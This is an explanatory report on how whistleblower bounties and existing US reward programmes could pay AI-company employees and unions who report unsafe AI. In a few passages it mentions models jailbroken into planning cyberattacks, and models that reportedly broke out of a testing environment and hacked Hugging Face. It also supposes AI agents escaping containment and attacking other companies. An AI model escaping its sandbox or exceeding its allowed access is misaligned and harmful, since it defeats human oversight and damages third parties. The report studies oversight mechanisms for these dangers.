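# Whistleblower bounties for reporting unsafe AI: how they would work for employees and unions

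## What is a whistleblower bounty, and what would one pay for in AI?

A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A whistleblower bounty is money the whistleblower receives if the report leads to a penalty or a recovery of funds. US statutes call this money an award, and most set it as a percentage of what the government collects, known as the award share. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, runs the best-known scheme. It awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people between 2012 and mid-2025, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

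A newer question is whether employees and unions who report unsafe AI should receive similar payments. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose a central office that would collect tips about wrongdoing from across the AI industry, investigate them, and pay people whose tips lead to a sanction.

Most whistleblower law instead provides anti-retaliation protection, which bars employers from punishing someone for reporting and lets a whistleblower who is punished recover what she lost. Typically she sues the employer or complains to a government agency, seeking compensation or her old job back, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a legal research organisation. LawAI counts only "a few" federal statutes that add substantial financial incentives.

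Suppose Ruth tests models for safety at an AI company, earns $300,000 a year, and tells a regulator that her employer published results for a test it never ran. If the company fires her and she spends a year out of work before a court finds that her report was the reason, anti-retaliation law can give her back her job and the $300,000 she lost, or double the lost pay under more generous statutes. If the company leaves her alone, she gets nothing under that law because she has lost nothing. A bounty depends on whether the regulator penalizes the company. If the regulator fines it $10 million and the award share is 20%, Ruth receives $2 million, whether or not anyone has punished her. If the regulator finds no breach, she receives no bounty, even if the company fired her for speaking up.

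A report must also meet different standards for job protection and for a bounty. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends protecting any disclosure that a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed. Under that standard, Ruth could keep her job after making a mistaken report, but she could not collect a bounty for it.

### From discovery to payment

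Ruth's $2 million would come at the end of a long sequence, and her report could fail at any point in it.

Ruth first notices that the company's internal records have no entry for the test. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 well-known cases, at least 67% of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half first went to someone inside their own organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone to someone outside it. So Ruth probably tells her manager, who answers that the release schedule left no time for the test. She then writes to the regulator, perhaps through a lawyer so that the agency does not learn her name.

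The regulator next decides whether to investigate, and few tips pass this stage. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. That is roughly one recipient for every 530 tips, though it is not a success rate, since awards are generally for tips from earlier years. Critics they cite blame thin staffing, with a team of 30 to 50 people reviewing all the tips.

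If the regulator does investigate, it must establish a breach of law for which it can impose a penalty. AI reports are especially likely to fail at this step, because the danger they describe may not be illegal. LawAI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model, with a little coaxing, provides extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. The company releases the model anyway. An employee who reports this gives the government information it badly needs, but she may not have reported an offence. A legislature can still protect her by covering reports of serious danger as well as reports of lawbreaking, but an award set as a share of the penalty gives her nothing if there is no penalty.

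If the regulator finds a violation in Ruth's case and fines the company, she still has to wait for her bounty. Existing federal programmes generally pay only after a case is finally resolved, often years later, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026). Appeals alone can take years. The bounty is a share of the money collected, so a fine that a bankrupt company never pays yields nothing. Once the money arrives, the agency sets Ruth's percentage and pays her.

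On 20 October 2026, the US Justice Department tried to shorten the wait for payment by announcing a programme that pays whistleblowers $10,000 to $30,000 once prosecutors bring criminal charges, with no large fine required. It covers fraud in health care and federal benefits. Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026) reports that commentators find the sums small beside the millions available elsewhere. The programme shows that a government can pay whistleblowers without tying the payment to a penalty, though prosecutors still need a suspected crime to charge.

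### Agency awards and private lawsuits

Ruth's case is an example of an agency award programme, in which a whistleblower tips off a regulator, and the regulator investigates and pays her if it collects a penalty. The other basic form is the qui tam suit, in which the whistleblower herself sues on the government's behalf and receives a share of what the suit recovers. The law calls her the relator, and a relator can be an organisation as well as a person. The main American example is the False Claims Act, under which a relator may receive up to 30% of the proceeds.

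In an agency programme, the regulator decides whether a case goes ahead, and one that is too busy or too timid can end the matter by doing nothing. A relator can go to a judge, and under the False Claims Act she can continue even if the Justice Department declines to join her. But she needs lawyers, evidence that will stand up in court and patience. The Act also covers only fraud involving federal money, such as the government contract fraud and tariff evasion described in National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*. Ruth could use it if her employer had sold the model to a federal agency on the strength of the invented test result. If the company sold only to private customers, she probably could not.

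### Bug bounties

Whistleblower bounties are easy to confuse with bug bounties, which technology companies already pay to outsiders who find flaws in their products. Bug bounties come from computer security, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, recommended that AI developers pilot them for bias and safety problems. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), a follow-up article by some of the same people (Avin, Belfield and colleagues), cites an early trial in July 2021, when Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could identify biases in its picture-cropping algorithm.

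In a bug bounty, the company writes the rules, chooses which flaws count and pays the finder. This works well when the company does not know about a flaw and would like to. It is useless when the company is hiding the flaw, since no company will reward people for exposing what it is hiding. For example, a researcher who discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous advice after a certain prompt has found a bug. If an employee knows that management saw the same finding months ago and deleted it from the safety report, that is evidence of misconduct, and the reward for it has to come from the government or a court judgment.

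### Unsafe practice at developers and in workplaces

The practices that a bounty might cover range from the training of the largest models to the software in an ordinary workplace.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, may skip safety tests or misreport the results. Bullock and Arnold, who work at LawAI, give a hypothetical example. A routine internal evaluation shows that a new model, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), can plan and execute cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to circumvent, and it misrepresents the test results in public. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal.

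The answer is now somewhat clearer in California, where the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and a report with each model release, and report safety incidents to the state. A false account of a test is therefore more likely to breach a specific duty than it was in 2025. But SB 53 targets risks of death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Damage of tens of millions of dollars falls well short, so the hypothetical company might still escape liability unless the attacks on infrastructure also threatened lives.

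Weak security is a separate danger, because a developer can test a model honestly and still fail to contain it. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other, unreleased models broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. An engineer who knew beforehand that models could escape such an environment would have had information worth paying for. The same is true of an engineer who knows that outsiders could steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model.

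Deployers are organisations that use AI in their own work, such as hospitals, warehouses and banks. Avin and colleagues list erroneous judgements from AI systems that physicians use, and accidents with robots, among the harms that concern people in the field. Suppose a hospital buys a system to rank emergency patients by urgency. Over several weeks, nurses notice that it ranks patients with early signs of sepsis too low. An internal review confirms this, but managers keep the system running because it has cut waiting times. No frontier developer is involved, and the harm may never come near 50 deaths. Any breach would be of patient-safety or negligence law. A bounty that covered only frontier developers would not cover these nurses, but a bounty for every harmful use of AI would need many regulators and statutes.

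### Why pay at all?

The argument for bounties is that insiders know what regulators cannot see but suffer serious harm for reporting it, and that a payment can offset that harm and so deter wrongdoing.

Ruth's missing test shows why inside knowledge matters, since its only trace was a gap in records that outsiders never see. Ganz and Koch argue that AI changes so quickly, and so few people outside the companies understand it, that employees can detect risks far better than regulators could. They add that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. That figure comes from a 2018 law review article and doesn't measure how often AI staff see dangers that outsiders miss. In Beri and Baker's sample at least 90% of whistleblowers were insiders, but famous cases dominate the sample, and the SEC's figure is 62%. Outsiders can sometimes work from public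 evidence, as Harry Markopolos did when he reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, but those who study AI can usually examine only the finished product. Governments can also demand information directly, through audits and incident reports, but the company often writes those reports itself, and an insider may be the only person who can tell that one is false.

The harm whistleblowers suffer is well documented, at least for prominent cases. Of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, 57% to 67% suffered retaliation, 43% to 57% suffered career damage, and 20% to 30% were unjustly dismissed (the ranges reflect cases with missing information). The sample leaves out people who reported quietly or decided not to report, so these rates may not hold for whistleblowers in general. AI staff have more to lose than most. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers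 at Anthropic, one of the largest frontier developers, at about $557,000 a year. Between 44% and 57% of that, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, is equity, which existing whistleblower statutes do not expressly protect. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country.

Ganz and Koch recommend that legislators strengthen protection by covering equity explicitly, doubling back pay, and giving temporary residence to whistleblowers whose visas depend on their employer. They do not propose a bounty. They would like fines for retaliation to go to the victim, as in California. This could leave a whistleblower better off than before, but only if her employer had retaliated against her.

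The case for going further is that a tribunal can order back pay, but it cannot make other companies in a small industry want to hire Ruth. A large enough bounty could make up for that. The prospect of bounties could also deter companies before anyone reports anything. Suppose that skipping a test gains a company $20 million and the fine is $50 million. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is $5 million and skipping the test is profitable. If bounties bring in enough tips to raise the odds to one in two, the expected fine is $25 million, which is more than the company gains by skipping the test.

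A bounty that depends on a penalty gives little incentive to someone who expects no penalty, and Beri and Baker found that in at least 40% of their cases the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. Large rewards may also distort what people report. *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage A Nation Of Paid Informants*, a commentary on the news service Mondaq, objects that a person who stands to gain millions has an obvious reason to emphasise whatever raises the value of the claim.

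### Does any government already pay for AI safety reports?

As of November 2026, no government appears to pay a bounty specifically for reports about AI safety. The laws and bills that deal with AI whistleblowers offer protection instead. METR's summary of SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act lists whistleblower protections but no payments. The main federal proposal in the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would bar retaliation against people who report AI dangers and security weaknesses. It is still pending, although its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The office that Beri and Baker propose has not been created. An AI employee can still earn an award under an existing programme if the misconduct is also,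 for example, securities fraud.

South Korea comes closest to a general scheme. It pays people who report violations of the public interest between 4% and 30% of the public money that their reports recover or save. The government plans to replace this sliding scale with a flat 30% of recovered revenue, the broadcaster SBS (2026) reported in September in *Budget for Public-Interest Report Rewards Leaps From 4.9 to 45.1 Billion Won*. The scheme covers only violations of listed statutes, of which there were 471 in 2023, according to the *Article-by-Article Commentary on the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act* by the country's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (2023). It is unclear whether the list now includes South Korea's AI Basic Act. That Act lets a minister investigate after a report or complaint, according to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, but its fines are low. The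 maximum for failing to label AI-generated content is 30 million won, about $20,400, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, and the government has promised companies at least a year's grace before it enforces penalties. If the reward scheme did apply, a 30% reward on that fine would be 9 million won, about $6,100.

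## How do existing reward programmes work, and do they reach AI companies?

The United States has no general law that pays whistleblowers. Congress has created reward programmes one at a time, for securities, commodities, tax, money laundering and vehicle defects, and each pays only for reports of offences in one agency's field. The False Claims Act adds payments for exposing fraud on the government. Congress wrote none of these laws with AI in mind, so an employee of an AI company who wants an award has to report conduct that one of them already covers.

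### The SEC programme from tip to award

Congress created the SEC's programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis, and several later schemes follow its design. In a variation of Ruth's case, her employer was selling shares and showed investors made-up results from the test it never ran.

A whistleblower files a form with the SEC. She can withhold her name only if a lawyer files for her. The lawyer checks who she is, and she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her. She does not have to tell her employer first. If she does, and then files with the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as though it had arrived on the day she told the company. This keeps her ahead of a colleague who goes to the SEC in the meantime.

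Ruth must provide her information voluntarily, which means before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the matter. The information must also be original, which means it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it from someone else. Directors, officers, and staff whose main job is compliance or internal audit generally cannot claim an award for what they learn in that role, unless 120 days have passed since they told the company's senior people or a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm. It is unclear how this would apply to AI safety staff. Ruth runs technical tests, which looks like engineering, but her employer could argue that her team does compliance work because it is responsible for enforcing the company's published safety rules.

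If the SEC brings a case and wins sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice, and Ruth has 90 days to claim an award. Staff then check whether her information contributed to the case. The SEC denies a claim if the tip never reached its enforcement staff or they did not use it, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the year to September 2025, it denied awards to 275 people and barred five others from the programme. It can ban anyone who files three or more frivolous claims.

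The total award in a case must be between 10% and 30% of the money collected. If the SEC expects a 30% award to be no more than $5 million, it presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30%, provided she took no part in the wrongdoing, did not unreasonably delay reporting it and did not interfere with her company's internal reporting system. On a $10 million fine, Ruth would therefore probably receive $3 million, rather than the $2 million calculated earlier from a 20% share. She could still get less if she gave investigators little help.

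In larger cases, the importance of the information counts most when the SEC sets an award. The SEC also raises an award if the whistleblower helps investigators, for instance by explaining complicated transactions or naming witnesses, if the violation is still harming investors, or if she used the company's internal reporting system. It reduces an award if she delayed reporting, took part in or profited from the misconduct, or interfered with internal reporting. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four for taking part in or benefiting from the misconduct. The rule on delay could affect AI staff with large holdings of company shares, since an engineer who waits a year for her shares to vest before reporting might lose part of her award.

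Colleagues can file together and split the money. In August 2025 the SEC awarded more than $4.5 million to whistleblowers who had jointly exposed their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project. All award money comes from a fund that the SEC fills with sanctions from violators, which held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. One whistleblower earned an award that year by helping staff understand a complex scheme, but received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any sanctions in the case.

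### Agreements that stop people reporting

An award is of little use to an employee who thinks her contract forbids her to claim it. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the SEC about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to impede such contact breaks the rule, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm Debevoise.

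The rule also protects a whistleblower's right to an award. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over severance agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. The case shows that the rule applies to privately held companies, and many AI developers are privately held. Whistleblowers invoked the rule against OpenAI in a 2024 complaint to the SEC.

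But the rule only covers contact with the SEC about securities, so it doesn't protect an engineer who wants to tell a health agency that a model gives useful advice on making pathogens. The SEC has also become less interested in enforcing it, according to Debevoise.

### Fewer dollars, more tips

The SEC awarded far less in fiscal 2025 than in the two years before, even as tips rose.

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Tips, leaving out two mass filers | People awarded | Total awarded |
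|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | about 11,000 | 68 | nearly $600 million |
| 2024 | about 25,000 | about 11,000 | 47 | over $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 15,000 | 48 | over $60 million |

Two people account for a large part of the tips. Together they sent the SEC about 7,000 in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, and about 12,000 in 2025, according to the SEC. An ordinary whistleblower's chances in 2024 were therefore better than the overall ratio of one award recipient for every 530 tips suggests. Without those two people's tips, the ratio was about one for every 230 in 2024 and one for every 310 in 2025.

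The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) ranks that year's total as the third highest in the programme's history. The total has fallen since then partly because there has been no very large award. The 2024 total includes about $98 million that two whistleblowers shared, according to the whistleblower law firm Phillips & Cohen, and the 2023 total includes a single award of $279 million. Without these awards, the totals still fall from roughly $320 million in 2023 to $157 million in 2024 and then to $60 million.

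The SEC did not explain the decline in its 2025 report. Debevoise suggests that staff are examining claims more strictly, and points to the space the SEC gave in that report to frivolous claims and reasons for denial. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents employees, links the decline to a 17% cut in the agency's staff and to new enforcement priorities. Fewer staff could well slow decisions on claims. New priorities are a weaker explanation, because awards usually follow fines from earlier years, so a drop in enforcement in 2025 should mostly reduce awards later. If that is right, awards may fall further.

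The SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million from its fund in 2025, more than the $60 million. Most of this cash settled awards from earlier years, since the amount the SEC still owed on awards fell by about $105 million.

In Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, whistleblower advocates warn that people will stop reporting if the SEC keeps refusing awards. The rise in tips during 2025 does not refute this warning, because the SEC published the low award total only in February 2026, after those tips had come in.

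### What the SEC could pay for in AI

The SEC can act when an AI company misleads investors, even if its shares aren't publicly traded, because securities fraud law also covers private fundraising. Under the main fraud rule, the SEC would have to prove that Ruth's employer made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that the statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor. An invented result for a named test could well meet this test, but a promise to "take safety seriously" probably would not, because courts tend to treat such language as sales talk.

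A whistleblower has an even harder case when the company said nothing. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the part of that rule on misleading statements. The missing fact must make something the company did say misleading. If Ruth's employer had skipped the test and told investors nothing about testing, she would probably have no securities violation to report.

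The AI cases so far have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. They paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively. Both penalties were far below the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award, so a whistleblower in either case would have received nothing.

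In February 2025, the SEC set up a unit for fraud involving emerging technologies, including AI. By the end of March 2026, it had brought only one AI fraud case under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to the law firm Debevoise. The firm also tells clients that the time limit for bringing fraud cases extends beyond the present administration, so a later SEC could take an interest in a tip that today's ignores.

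### Suing on the government's behalf

Ruth's other route is a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act. A company that loses such a suit owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim.

A relator files her complaint under seal, so the court keeps it secret even from the company, and gives the Justice Department a written account of her evidence. The department has 60 days to decide whether to join the suit, and judges often extend this, sometimes for years. If it joins, it takes the lead and she receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds. If it declines, she can continue alone for 25% to 30%. A losing company also pays her reasonable legal costs. The government can still settle the case or ask the judge to dismiss it over her objection.

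Suppose Ruth's employer sold its model to a federal agency for $4 million, and the agency would not have bought it without the invented test result. If the court treats the whole price as the government's loss, the company owes $12 million before penalties. Ruth receives $1.8 million to $3 million if the government joins, and $3 million to $3.6 million if she wins without it. But the court may decide an untested model was still worth something to the agency, which would reduce both the loss and her share.

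The seal works better for reports of fraud than for reports of danger. It lets investigators gather evidence before a company knows about the suit, but while the seal lasts, Ruth may not tell the public about the suit, and her employer may go on selling the model to everyone else.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, was a relator in suits over oil royalties in the 1990s, and a union might become one too. A relator need not have lost anything, but she must file first, since the Act blocks a second suit based on the same facts. If the facts are already public, she generally needs independent knowledge that adds something important. A court can cut her share if she planned the fraud, and she gets nothing if convicted for her part in it.

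Brian Markus, whose job resembled that of an AI security engineer, has already received a reward under the Act. He was head of cybersecurity at Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines for the US government. He alleged that the company had misrepresented its compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in its federal contracts. The government did not join his suit. The company settled for $9 million in 2022, without admitting liability, and Markus received $2.61 million, or 29%. An engineer at an AI company could bring a similar suit if her employer made false promises to a federal customer about protecting model weights, testing for dangerous capabilities or keeping a person in charge of decisions.

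She would have to show that the promise mattered to the government, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a false statement counts only if it is material to the decision to pay. If an agency learns that a supplier skipped its safety tests and keeps paying, the supplier has a strong defence. Agencies can make such suits easier by writing specific tests into AI contracts and refusing to pay when the tests are missing.

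The False Claims Act can apply to organisations that use AI and bill federal health programmes. A hospital makes false claims if it knowingly uses software to record conditions its patients do not have and bills the government for them. A hospital with faulty triage software is a harder case, because its bills may be accurate even though it is putting patients in danger.

### The challenge to qui tam suits

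Companies have been arguing in court that qui tam suits violate Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the President, requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and sets out how the government appoints its officers. They say a relator exercises executive power although nobody has appointed her and the President cannot fire her. Supporters of the Act reply that the government can take over a suit or ask a judge to end it, and that Congress has passed laws of this kind since the 1790s.

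The leading case began in 2019, when Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several other health companies. She alleged that they had exaggerated patients' illnesses to obtain higher Medicare payments. In 2024 a federal trial judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, dismissed the suit, ruling that Zafirov was acting as a federal officer without a valid appointment.

A unanimous panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, vacated that decision on 1 September 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026). A relator's role ends with her one case. The judges held that relators are not officers because they do not occupy a "continuing position" established by law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions Against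 Appointments Clause Challenge*.

The panel sent the other two arguments, about the President's executive power and his duty to see the laws carried out, back to the trial court. Judge Mizelle will consider them unless the Supreme Court agrees to hear the case first, which requires four justices' votes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Eleventh Circuit Reverses Zafirov, Holding That FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions Are Constitutional*. Three justices have already invited challenges of this kind, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions*. The question could also reach the Supreme Court through the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware and heard an appeal over a $1.64 billion qui tam award in March 2026. That appeal and another in the Fifth Circuit were still pending in September, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov,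 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, and the Justice Department had stepped into one pending case to defend the Act.

Qui tam suits in the Eleventh Circuit continue as before, and four other appeals courts had already rejected constitutional challenges to them, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). But if the Supreme Court accepted the remaining arguments against these suits, a new law letting AI employees sue for the government would probably be invalid too. An agency award programme would be much safer, because the agency brings the case and the whistleblower only supplies information.

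### Vehicle safety

The closest precedent for paying people who report physical danger is in the car industry. In 2015 Congress authorised awards for employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, runs the programme. If sanctions exceed $1 million, it may pay 10% to 30% of the money it collects to someone who supplies original information about a defect, a breach of a safety standard or a failure to report problems. The problem reported must be likely to create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

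Unlike the SEC, NHTSA generally expects whistleblowers to report internally first if the company has a system that protects them from retaliation. But an engineer can go straight to the regulator if she reasonably expects retaliation or reasonably believes that the company already knows about the problem, and the agency can waive the requirement for good cause. Ruth's company knows that it skipped the test, so under a rule like this she could still go straight to the regulator.

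The first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer in South Korea. In 2016 he told NHTSA that the company was not dealing properly with engine defects that could make cars stall or catch fire. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia accepted civil penalties totalling $210 million. They had to pay $81 million up front and spend another part on safety improvements, and NHTSA deferred the rest. In November 2021 the agency awarded Kim more than $24 million, the maximum 30% of the cash it had collected. He would have received $63 million if the percentage had applied to the full $210 million. An AI regulator that settled cases by making companies spend money on safety would also reduce its whistleblowers' awards, unless the law counted that spending.

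Kim waited five years for his money. NHTSA completed the programme's detailed rules in December 2024, nine years after Congress passed the law.

NHTSA's whistleblower programme covers automated driving. The agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver assistance, so an employee who knows that her company hid a crash may have a claim. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. If an insider's tip had led to that penalty, the award would have been between $150,000 and $450,000, which is about a year's pay or less for many engineers. A $1 million penalty would have brought no award. The programme does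 not cover staff at companies that only operate automated vehicles and do not make, supply or sell them.

Vehicle law also requires a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect to notify NHTSA and recall the vehicles, even if they meet every specific standard, so hiding the defect is itself a violation. An engineer who finds that an automated car fails to recognise wheelchair users therefore needs evidence that the failure is a safety defect and that her company knew and did not act, but she does not need a specific rule about wheelchair users. Most AI law lacks such a duty, and no equivalent federal law requires the developer of a chatbot or coding agent to recall a dangerous model.

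### Other federal programmes

The remaining programmes work the same way in narrower fields. The Justice Department explicitly modelled its *Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024) on the schemes for securities, commodities and money laundering, to cover corporate crime that they miss.

| Programme | What must happen before payment | Payment | AI conduct it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
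| Commodities (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) | Sanctions over $1 million | 10–30% of money collected | Fraud over AI trading tools, or trading algorithms that manipulate markets |
| Tax (Internal Revenue Service) | Tax is collected; the guaranteed share generally requires more than $2 million in dispute | 15–30% of money collected | Tax evasion by an AI company, with no link to safety |
| Money laundering and sanctions (Treasury) | Sanctions over $1 million | 10–30% of money collected | A bank that knowingly relies on failing AI to detect laundering; sales that break US sanctions |
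| Justice Department corporate pilot | Forfeiture over $1 million | Up to 30% of the first $100 million, up to 5% of the next $400 million; no minimum | Bribery by an AI company, or fraud in selling AI to the government |
| Justice Department antitrust programme | Criminal fine of at least $1 million | 15–30% of the fine | Companies that use pricing software to collude |
| Justice Department fraud programme (October 2026) | Criminal charges | $10,000–30,000 | AI tools used to defraud federal health or benefit programmes |

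The corporate pilot is the broadest of the Justice Department's schemes and the least certain to pay. It started on 1 August 2024 and runs for three years. The department does not have to pay anything, however useful a tip is, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)*. The maximum award on $500 million of forfeited proceeds would be $50 million. The pilot's subjects include crimes involving financial institutions, foreign and domestic corruption, and health care offences, according to the Justice Department. In May 2025 the department added tariff evasion, some immigration offences and fraud in government purchasing, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Division Offers New Incentives For Reporting Antitrust Violations*. The antitrust programme in the table works with the US Postal Service, which pays the rewards.

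The newest scheme is the Justice Department's programme of payments to whistleblowers at the charging stage, announced on 20 October 2026 (Justice Department, 2026). It resulted from a directive of 1 October by Colin McDonald, the head of the department's National Fraud Enforcement Division, who ordered his staff to design incentives for whistleblowers with credible information about fraud. The department says it pays early because whistleblowers want certainty about the amount and timing. They remain eligible for larger awards under other schemes if their tips lead to big penalties.

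The terms are simpler than the SEC's in some respects, with no minimum loss, but only individuals can claim, which rules out a union. The scheme generally excludes officers, directors and compliance staff, according to Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions*. It also excludes people who took a meaningful part in the crime, although the department can make an exception for someone who played a very minor role, according to A&O Shearman. The Treasury is contributing $25 million over an initial three-year term, which would pay for about 830 to 2,500 rewards if all of it went on them.

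For AI companies, the directive may matter more than the small rewards. One of its four priorities for corporate investigations is fraud in government contracts, according to National Law Review's *Justice Department Issues Memorandum Outlining Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. It also tells prosecutors to give great weight to conduct that threatens Americans' safety or security, including military readiness. A company that lied to the Defense Department about the reliability of an AI targeting system would fit both descriptions. But the safety factor does not make unsafe AI a crime, because it only helps prosecutors decide how to treat a fraud they have already found.

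### Dangerous conduct that breaks none of these rules

Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco acknowledged in August 2024 that the older programmes left gaps (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks on New Corporate Whistleblower Awards*). The Justice Department's additions have filled some gaps in the law on corporate crime, but they have done little for safety because their rewards still depend on a crime or a fine.

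If the developer of the model that helps someone make a bioweapon warns investors of serious risks and has no federal contract that requires a safety test, it can release the model without making a false statement that the SEC could punish or a false claim under the False Claims Act. Neither the vehicle programme nor anything else in the table applies.

An engineer who knows that AI agents can break out of their testing environment is in much the same position. She might have a qui tam suit like Markus's if the company had promised a federal customer that the environment was secure. Without such a promise to anyone, she would have no claim to a bounty, even if the agents later attacked other companies.

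Ordinary workplaces have the same gap. If a warehouse sped up its robots after its own engineers warned that workers would be hurt, the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, could investigate and fine the company, but it has no programme that pays whistleblowers a share of the fine. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, has no such programme either. The nurses who report the hospital's triage software may have a strong complaint to a patient-safety regulator, but they would earn nothing for it unless the hospital had also defrauded someone.

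State AI law has not closed the gap, since California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers protection but no payment.

In AI, the existing programmes mostly cover dishonesty, which gives developers a perverse incentive to promise less. An insider may have a fraud to report if a developer publishes a detailed testing plan and ignores it, but probably not if it publishes no plan and runs no tests, even though the second developer may be more dangerous. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring the tests, so that skipping them would be a violation whatever the company had said.

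## Does paying whistleblowers expose more wrongdoing?

If the law required AI companies to run safety tests, skipping one would be an offence, but insiders who knew about it might still keep quiet. A bounty is worth having only if it brings in reports that the government would not otherwise receive, or if companies behave better because they fear such reports. Nearly all the evidence on either point concerns fraud, mostly in the United States, and it suggests that rewards work fairly well against fraud.

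Researchers can count only the wrongdoing that somebody has exposed, so a rise in tips could mean that more people are reporting wrongdoing or that there is more of it to report. Tips to the SEC rose steadily in the first ten years of its programme, but this does not prove that the programme deterred anyone, according to *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school. The more convincing studies therefore compare industries, courts or companies in which the rewards differ.

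### Health care against other industries

Health care companies earn much of their revenue from government programmes, so their employees can often bring a qui tam suit when they discover fraud. Employees of clothing retailers usually cannot, which makes it natural to compare health care with other industries.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this difference in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits against US companies from 1996 to 2004. They kept only companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

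When someone other than the company exposed the fraud, it was an employee in 17% of cases, an auditor in 10% and the SEC in 7%. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how heavily the government regulated each industry and how many layers of management its companies had.

The 41% comes from a small sample, as the percentages imply roughly 20 health-care cases, of which employees exposed eight or nine. Health care could also differ from other industries in ways the researchers did not measure. For example, billing clerks and nurses can compare a bill with the treatment a patient received, while few workers in other industries can see fraud so directly.

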